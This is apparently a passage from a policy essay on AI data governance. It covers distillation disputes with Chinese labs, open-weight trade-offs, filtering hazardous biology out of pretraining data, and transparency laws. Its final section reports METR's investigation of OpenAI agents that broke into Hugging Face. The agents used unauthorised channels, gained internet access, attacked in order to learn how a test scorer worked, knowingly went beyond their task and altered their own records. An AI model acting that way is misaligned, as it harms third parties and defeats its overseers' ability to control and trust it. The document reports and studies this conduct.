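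American suspicions of DeepSeek predate R1. As early as 2024, according to the online law and policy journal Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

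Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* breaks down the exchanges by company. Anthropic's September report added much larger figures.

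| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

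These are one company's counts of its competitors' behaviour, and outsiders can't check them. They also count exchanges rather than training examples. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and that most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning up data it had already collected.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute that the 16 million exchanges in the February figures contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and points out that even a third of this would be far more than R1's whole fine-tuning set. This comparison is too loose to apply to DeepSeek, which accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it got between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the 6.4 billion in R1's set, and R1's training data was complete by January 2025 in any case. The comparison holds for Moonshot and MiniMax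 and, if the September count is right, now holds for DeepSeek too.

CNAS also argues that these companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not helping them. Their use of distillation is good evidence that they expect to benefit, but it doesn't show by how much.

None of the companies named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter of 10 June, alleging 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

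In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record.

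Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable. It does less to rule out that Moonshot trained K3 on some of Fable's outputs near the end, since fine-tuning can take hours. The 15 days may also understate how long Fable had been available. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that on 30 June Anthropic said it would *restore* customers' access to Fable after the government lifted export controls, so some people must have had it earlier.

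The official evidence has problems. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data for K3. Anthropic's account of Moonshot, published the same month, describes requests that went overwhelmingly to Opus, another Claude model, and doesn't mention Fable. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies might mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their advisory dates the collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI gave away for anyone to use. The accusations may still be true, and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish. But these problems make it hard to accept on trust their strongest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and not a supplement to it.

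China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Distillation is indeed common in both, and Anthropic itself calls the technique legitimate but objects to its use without permission. Several experts in Shen's report replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, which leaves the American companies relying largely on their terms of use. Reddit makes much the same argument against Anthropic, based on Reddit's own terms. Anthropic's complaint differs in that it also alleges stolen payment cards and false identities, but it is awkward for Anthropic to want courts to enforce its terms against scrapers of Claude while it resists Reddit's.

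Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. If so, Anthropic received those customers' private documents and passwords, and people who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service may at times have been testing Claude. Researchers who ran the downloaded weights would have avoided this problem.

### Who gains and what it costs

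Reasoning traces help poorer developers more than rich ones, the reverse of the usual argument about open data. The leading developer already has its own traces, while a follower with a free base model can train on someone else's for a few thousand dollars. Traces reduce capability concentration more than any other kind of data discussed so far. The UK's AI Security Institute found that by mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Distillation is one possible cause of the narrower gap.

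A student model doesn't automatically overtake its teacher this way, though it can go further with its own reinforcement learning. Distillation is also limited to the questions the teacher answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's computer security skills and eventually gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results.

Student models don't necessarily acquire their teacher model's safeguards. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests through separate training, and a developer that collects only useful answers doesn't copy those refusals. Anthropic says that in its own research, a student could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability transfers. This is plausible, and worrying if true, because filtering out dangerous topics wouldn't prevent it. But Anthropic's report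 gives no figures for the experiment, and the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Weak safeguards are also partly the developer's choice. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes a 2025 government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, while American models complied with 8 per cent. DeepSeek could have trained its model to refuse more of these requests, wherever its training data came from.

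The economic worry is that copying makes it unprofitable to develop a new ability first. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on an ability that earns $150 million a month until rivals match it. A twelve-month lead brings in $1.8 billion, but a five-month lead brings in only $750 million, a loss of $250 million. Vincent and colleagues describe the general problem. Because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, so people who invest in producing it must restrict access to earn a return. They note that AI companies train on scraped text, and that other companies then try to train on those companies' outputs.

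According to Uren, Anthropic's June letter says that distillation turns hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. Whether distillation deters investment is hard to test, because nobody can observe the models that companies decided not to build. The effect on publication is easier to see, because reasoning traces used to be visible and now mostly aren't. But many of the companies accused of copying publish their weights, so a successful crackdown could leave small developers and academics with weaker free models. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* says that crackdowns on distillation favour "whoever already owns the compute". It also points out that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation before signing the industry letter on open weights, which calls distillation an ordinary technique. Anthropic did not sign that letter.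 Its position, as quoted by Willison, is to crack down on industrial-scale distillation without banning open weights.

### Antitrust protection in return for open models

American developers say they could defend themselves better if they could share what they know about the copying, but their lawyers worry that this could violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding. Just Security reports that employees of leading companies often give antitrust concerns as the main reason they don't cooperate more, and that in late 2024 the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

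In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposed that Congress protect companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security threats and distillation. In return, any company that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of their risks.

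The Manhattan Institute paper calls for a regular schedule of American open releases because they are now occasional and voluntary, so developers can't plan around them and build on Chinese models instead. In the year to February 2026, Chinese models had 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones 36.5 per cent. Regular releases would also let many hosting companies compete to run the same American model, which would push the price towards the cost of computing. As an example of what happens without good American open models, the paper cites the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Safeguards on frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack, and it finished the work with a Chinese model on its own servers.

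The trade would also help safety researchers. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read its full traces, so outsiders could again study how American models reason, though not the newest ones.

But rivals could read the traces too. A company that joined the safe harbour to stop distillation would publish, on a schedule, a model that anyone could distil from without being noticed. A released model also has to be good enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the company's intellectual property. Gupta and his colleagues acknowledge that the zone where all this is possible is narrow. It gets narrower as Chinese models catch up, because the American release then has to be closer to the frontier.

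Another objection to open weights is that a release is permanent. Supporters see the developer's loss of control as a strength, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Users can also strip out the safeguards, sometimes in minutes, so criminals may run a different version of the model from the one that passed its tests. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies that people can also get round a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. That is true, but the owner of a closed model can still cut those users off. A better answer is to strip out the safeguards before testing, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model in 2025, and to approve a release only if the result is still acceptable.

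The safe harbour could harm competition. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that AI companies cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete, so a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a rival's model can reach the market. A shared list of suspected distillers could have a similar effect if it included start-ups that were merely heavy users. Congress would need to define the permitted cooperation tightly, especially since Amodei has asked for something much broader, a waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such limits as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing safe harbours give only partial protection.

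It is also unclear how much the companies would give up for the protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already set up a joint mechanism against distillation by May 2026, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Uren doubts that government action will achieve much, because a large and profitable grey market sells access to American models to students, programmers and hobbyists in China. The market also produces records of their conversations, which model makers can buy. If the companies can already share most of what they need, or if sharing it wouldn't stop the copying, few of them will want to give away a good model every year in exchange.

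## Biological data that could help build weapons

Anthropic worries that reasoning traces can make a student model better at dangerous biology even when the traces hardly mention biology. Training a model on biological data teaches it the subject more directly. Diffusion is most dangerous when those data describe what makes a virus spread or kill.

### What open databases made possible

Since 1971 scientists have deposited the shapes of proteins in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. Google DeepMind used about 170,000 of these structures to train AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from the order of its building blocks. AlphaFold also compared each protein with related ones in public sequence databases, because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together as species evolve. Working out a single structure in the laboratory can take months or years,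 so no company could have built the archive alone.

A rich company built AlphaFold, rather than the people who filled the archive, much as Bostrom's argument about compute would predict. But everyone else still had the data, and academics later used them to train a copy called OpenFold.

*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post on a report by the US National Academies, describes biological data as the leading indicator of what AI will be able to do in biology. It adds that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. One well-made dataset could therefore make a large difference in a neglected area, whether crop disease or the spread of viruses.

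Genome models also depend on public archives. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA) from more than 128,000 genomes. The model learns to predict the next letter, as a language model predicts the next word. Organisms with a fatal mutation rarely survive to appear in a database, so the model tends to give such mutations a low probability. Researchers can use these probabilities to guess which changes in a human gene cause disease. The institute announced in *AI can now model and design the genetic code* that it was releasing the training data, code and model parameters.

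The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, according to Nvidia, which helped to build it. Training it would cost about $3 million by the 6*ND* formula and the chip prices used earlier, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier language model. Compute is a weaker barrier in this field, which makes the data more important. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that when computing and code are widely available, controls on data may be among the most effective ways to stop dangerous biological abilities from spreading.

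### The viruses missing from Evo 2

The makers of the AI model Evo 2 trained it without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. They kept data on bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that they excluded the eukaryotic viruses for safety reasons, and that the model then performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans.

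Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) write in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that the exclusion made the model worse at modelling human virus sequences and at the practical predictions researchers make from them. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a similar result for ESM3, a protein model whose scores on virus benchmarks fell noticeably when its developers removed viral proteins from the training data.

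Evo has designed working bacteriophages, which its makers kept in the training data when they excluded human viruses. The New York Times (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made DNA from 285 bacteriophage genomes that Evo had suggested, and 16 of them produced viable new viruses. These viruses are more than 90 per cent similar to known ones and dangerous only to the bacterium *E. coli*, as Scientific American points out. The experiment is reassuring about the exclusion, because Evo succeeded with the kind of virus it had learned from, but less so about the technology, because it shows that a model can design a working virus.

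Evo 2's training data left out the genomes of human viruses, but those genomes are still in public databases. Later work suggests that such exclusions do not reliably last once other people can retrain the model. The exclusion also makes Evo 2 of little help to someone designing a vaccine against a human virus.

Other developers have set different limits. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model trained on viruses, notes that the AlphaFold 3 web server blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. Its developers judged their model to be low-risk, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in its training data infect humans. The model in *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* was trained on human pathogens, but its developers argue that it is much less risky than Evo because it analyses sequences and does not write new ones. Both arguments are reasonable,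 but each team was assessing its own model.

Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped write the proposal for controls on data, says developers have no expert guidance on which data are dangerous. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), she says some are making their best guess.

### Filtering hazardous text out of a language model

The same question arises for ordinary language models, which can learn hazardous biology from papers and web pages. Developers add most safeguards after pretraining, by training the model to refuse hazardous requests. The knowledge remains in the model, and several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can usually make it accessible again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested whether leaving hazardous text out of the pretraining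 data makes a model harder to retrain for harmful use.

They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. By the same arithmetic as for Evo 2, each model would cost about $32,000 to train, so a well-funded university group could repeat the experiment.

People who make public corpora already filter out junk and duplicates, and the team added a filter for hazardous biology. Software first searched every document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and flagged about 8 per cent of them. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then sort the flagged documents into those to keep and those to remove. In the strict version of the filter, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. In the milder version, they used the classifier for the last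 50 billion tokens of training, and it let through nearly half of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

The team measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

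In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of hazardous text. The team found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

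The filter's main advantage was that it made the knowledge hard to put back. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. This matters for open-weight models because companies routinely retrain them on their own documents and could unintentionally remove a weaker safeguard.

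### Where the filter fails

A model that has not learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. The filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, which a search tool could also provide. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so it complements filtering, but no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

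Filtering also seems to work for removing knowledge but not for changing behaviour. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers can remove a precise scientific fact because it appears in few documents, whereas a model can produce rude text without having learned any particular fact. They also added false information about hazardous biology to the training data, but this had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

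The models were small, handled only text and performed worse than others of their size, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. The test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. An attacker might also find a better method than any the team tried.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and those were deliberately harmless. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, an open-weight model's safeguard depends partly on whether someone else has published the dataset that would undo it.

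The team published the models and the code so that others could test them. Researchers can compare a filtered model with an unfiltered version to see how removing the text changed the model's internals. The team withheld the text that the filter had removed. That text came from the public web, so anyone else who wanted it would have to do the sorting themselves. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their own training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Outsiders learned more about filtering from this open project than from all of those companies. Because the project's models were weaker than existing ones, releasing them gave almost no help to anyone who wanted a more capable model.

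### Five levels of access

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes controlling some biological data before any AI developer gets them. The scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter restrictions on data that are more likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

| Level | Data covered | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
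| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for the particular project |
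| 4 | Data on variants with traits more dangerous than those found in nature | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a form of structured access in which they bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY already handles health records in England this way. An environment for AI would need far more computing power. It would also have to stop people from taking out a model trained on the most hazardous data, because the model may contain much of what made the data dangerous.

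The rules would apply only to new data. Almost all existing level 1 sequences would stay public, including the genomes that Evo 2's makers left out. The scheme would therefore help most at levels 3 and 4, where the data come from slow, expensive experiments that scientists have yet to do.

Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers endorsed only controls on data in general. They did so at a conference marking 50 years since scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on rules for genetic engineering. Their endorsement of the principle is significant, but it does not extend to the five levels.

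### Who would decide

An independent Pathogen Data Board, set up by the US Congress, would write the rules. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. A scientist planning an experiment would classify the data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

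Much of this design responds to past failures. Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, decide who may see people's genetic data. They can take months, scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. NIH rules on hazardous research bind only the institutions it funds, so a private company can ignore them, whereas everyone would have to comply with the new proposal.

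Bloomfield and colleagues accept that open data speed up discovery and that governments should be wary of restricting them. But scientists would still have to wait for permission, even with a fixed deadline and a right of appeal. The secure environments would also be expensive, and the proposal relies on Congress to pay for a shared one so that small laboratories can comply.

### Objections from open science

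*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia writer who admires the proposal, asks how it would have worked in January 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and vaccine makers used such data to choose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of those studies would probably have fallen into level 3 or 4.

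Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January nobody knew how significant the outbreak would be, so an expert panel would have had to decide before it had the evidence. One answer would be to reverse the default and keep data on a newly discovered human disease open until the panel votes to restrict them. That would protect the early response, but if the panel later decided that the data were dangerous, they would already be public and could not be recalled.

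The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs measurements of how viruses behave, such as how easily they spread, to learn how to change that behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, however, that several models already predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce from sequences alone. If models can infer enough from sequences, restricting the measurements achieves little, and the levels would need revision.

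Trump and colleagues suggest that large collections of genomes from harmless organisms may also contribute to advanced abilities. If so, a substantial share of biological data is dangerous. Narrow restrictions would then miss much of the problem, while broad ones would close the databases that made AlphaFold possible. The results from Evo 2 and ESM3 are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, because both models did badly on viruses left out of their training data despite training on enormous amounts of other biological data, though larger models might generalise better.

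The rules would also fail if only one country adopted them. A laboratory abroad could publish the same measurements, and everyone could download them.

### Attackers and defenders

Hazardous biological data are often dual-use. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for comparing how much publication helps attackers and defenders. In this framework, the benefit to attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge without publication and whether they could use it. The benefit to defenders depends on the same two factors and three others: how many extra people would work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

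Shevlane and Dafoe developed the framework partly in response to the argument over GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied the model, had told them that people who find flaws in software often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that software is unusually easy to defend. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and it reaches millions of computers automatically. There is no such fix for a biological virus. Some are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine.

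The answers to most of these questions weigh against publishing new measurements of dangerous viruses. Few attackers could make the measurements themselves, because the experiments need expensive laboratories and rare skills, so publication would give attackers data they otherwise lack. Defenders would benefit too, but a vaccine takes months to develop at best and then has to reach billions of people.

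It is less clear whether attackers could use the data. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A large state programme could run the experiments itself, while a lone amateur could do nothing with a table of measurements. The concern is groups in between, such as a well-funded one with a few trained biologists. Even they would have to turn a digital design into physical DNA and then into a working virus, and Gavi notes that each stage is another opportunity to stop them. But an AI system that helps people apply what they read would extend the zone to less skilled groups.

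Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Researchers should, in their view, set aside the common defense that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because every laboratory could use it to excuse itself.

The framework can also be used to compare ways of sharing, and this gives the best argument for graded access. Most serious defenders work for vaccine companies, hospitals, universities and public health agencies, so a data provider can check who they are. If approval is quick, they lose little, and anonymous attackers cannot get the data. The same restriction on WebText or the Pile would have excluded some of their most valuable users, including students and volunteers whom no committee would have known to invite.

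Shevlane and Dafoe's framework deliberately excludes structural risks, such as military instability, and the benefits of publication that are unrelated to security, such as faster science and economic growth. Someone applying it can therefore favour restriction without weighing how restriction affects the balance of power between those who have access and those who do not.

### Fewer hands on the data

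Restricting access to a dataset can reduce the risk of misuse even if the approval process is no good at spotting bad intentions, because fewer groups have the data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 groups could use a dataset and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing it. If all of them have it, the chance that at least one misuses it is 63 per cent. If only 20 approved groups have it, the chance is 2 per cent.

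The other 980 groups lose the data, and the 20 approved groups have an ability that nobody else can match or easily check. Approval doesn't make them safe. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Some governments have run secret weapons programmes, and a government that decides who may study dangerous viruses can approve its own programme.

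Trump and colleagues are concerned about who would count as trusted. They would start with those who can reduce the risk in practice, such as diagnostic laboratories, companies that screen DNA orders, and scientists in the regions where outbreaks are most likely to do harm. The easy choice would be institutions with prestige, government contacts and large computing contracts, but these already have most of the advantages. OpenAI has begun to choose by offering a programme called Rosalind Biodefense to selected developers and government partners.

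Trump and colleagues propose temporary restrictions on new biological models. A developer would hold a model back when tests showed a specific dangerous ability, and outside experts would use the time to improve defences such as DNA screening. The restriction would end once the experts had finished and published an account of what had changed. Trump and colleagues warn that without this account, outsiders can't tell whether the delay protected the public or the developer's market. Temporary restrictions suit models whose dangers defenders can prepare for, but they suit level 4 data less well because measurements of an enhanced virus may be just as dangerous in ten years.

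Concentration is still a smaller worry here than with general training data. Exclusive access to measurements of viruses would put a laboratory ahead in virology and perhaps in vaccines, but it would not give a company a better chatbot or programming assistant. Bostrom remarked in 2016 that many datasets matter mainly to one application, and this still holds for most of the data that levels 3 and 4 would cover.

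Closed models could follow the same pattern. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter hazardous biological information out of its model and keep it in a separate database, which the model would consult only for trusted users. Everyone could use the model's general abilities, but the company would decide who could also use the hazardous information.

Restricting a small amount of data might make it easier to share models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that releasing a model is less worrying if access to the data someone would need to retrain it for harm is controlled. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* give this some support, at least for small models. A developer could then publish a capable model with the dangerous knowledge filtered out, and small companies and academics would get nearly all of its value. This would work only while the restricted data stayed secure,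 because one leaked copy would weaken the safeguards of every model already released.

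## Describing or inspecting data without releasing it

AI companies have begun letting a few outsiders inspect some of their records on the premises without releasing them, much as the proposed rules would handle dangerous biological data. Lawmakers have taken a simpler approach, requiring developers to describe their training data publicly.

### Summaries that the law requires

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, including the kinds of data, how the developer acquired and filtered them, and whether they contain personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic text. The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary". Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025,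 developers must name the large public datasets they used and the web domains they scraped most heavily, but they do not have to publish the scraped content.

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds the early filings vague. OpenAI's California filing lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. These categories cover almost every place a developer could get text, so a novelist can't tell from the filing whether OpenAI used her books. OpenAI had described the data for its o3 and o4-mini models in much the same way. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how open developers are, gave OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquired that data.

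OpenAI's 2019 footnote on WebText was detailed enough for two students to rebuild the corpus from it. That gives companies a reason to describe their training data vaguely. Copyright lawsuits give them another, because a precise summary could be used as evidence.

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the California law in court. It argues that making it reveal trade secrets breaches the Fifth Amendment, which limits the government's power to take property, and that making it publish a summary breaches the First, which protects free speech. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. If a filing as general as OpenAI's satisfies the law, xAI can comply without revealing many secrets. Its argument would get stronger if regulators demanded more detail.

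Orr's main criticism, which would apply even to a detailed list, is that knowing what is in a dataset doesn't explain why someone put it there or how anyone could contest the choice. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers select pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that developers write their documentation afterwards and make a messy series of decisions look tidy, which hides that they could have chosen differently.

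The Common Pile describes the tests behind its mix of sources, so someone who disagrees with the mix can repeat them. But competitors can also use the results, and would gain more from them than from a list of websites they could crawl themselves. The more fully a developer explains its choices, the more it helps others build a similar model.

Developers could disclose their choices about safety without teaching rivals much about building a better chatbot. If a developer explained how it filtered out hazardous biology and how much text it removed, outsiders could judge the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had given precise details of this kind. AB 2013 already covers filtering, so regulators could start there.

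For some research, such as the memorisation tests on the Pile, no summary can replace the text itself.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

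The team worked mainly with two sets of records. One was a copy of a message board, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, that the agents had improvised inside a shared software store. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work, including the raw reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from its customers. The team also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

By checking random messages, METR found that the first records it received from OpenAI were far from complete. OpenAI initially supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the writers of only three of those in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent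 of the activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen with a simple search, some of which METR already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a particular agent.

OpenAI's report covers a longer period. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI admits in the report that it did not know about the breach for a week. The report also connects the agents' behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible and to very generous limits on time and reasoning. But it does not include any code, any of the agents' real messages, or the prompt that OpenAI's researchers had given them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises what the models did, such as communicating through unauthorised channels and gaining internet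 access.

METR could say much more about how the agents worked together and why. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer for a cybersecurity test worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. They had worked out how to generate those answers within hours of finding one another, though press accounts had mostly assumed that the attack was meant to steal them. The reasoning traces also showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task and that ethical doubts very rarely stopped them.

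A developer who believed the press accounts might respond by guarding the answers better. METR's findings suggest that this would not have addressed the problem, and METR needed the traces to reach those findings.

### What METR could not check

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except an outline of the scope and terms. It allowed the report to include 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

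The team could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to rely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened in the ten days before 6 July, when a fresh installation erased an earlier message board. Some of the agents had also altered small parts of their own records.

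Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. The investigators were relying on the company's product to examine itself, though nobody could have read that much text by hand in six days.

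The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR would want for a thorough inquiry. Investigators would run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. OpenAI provided transcripts and interviews, but not the main model or its training data.

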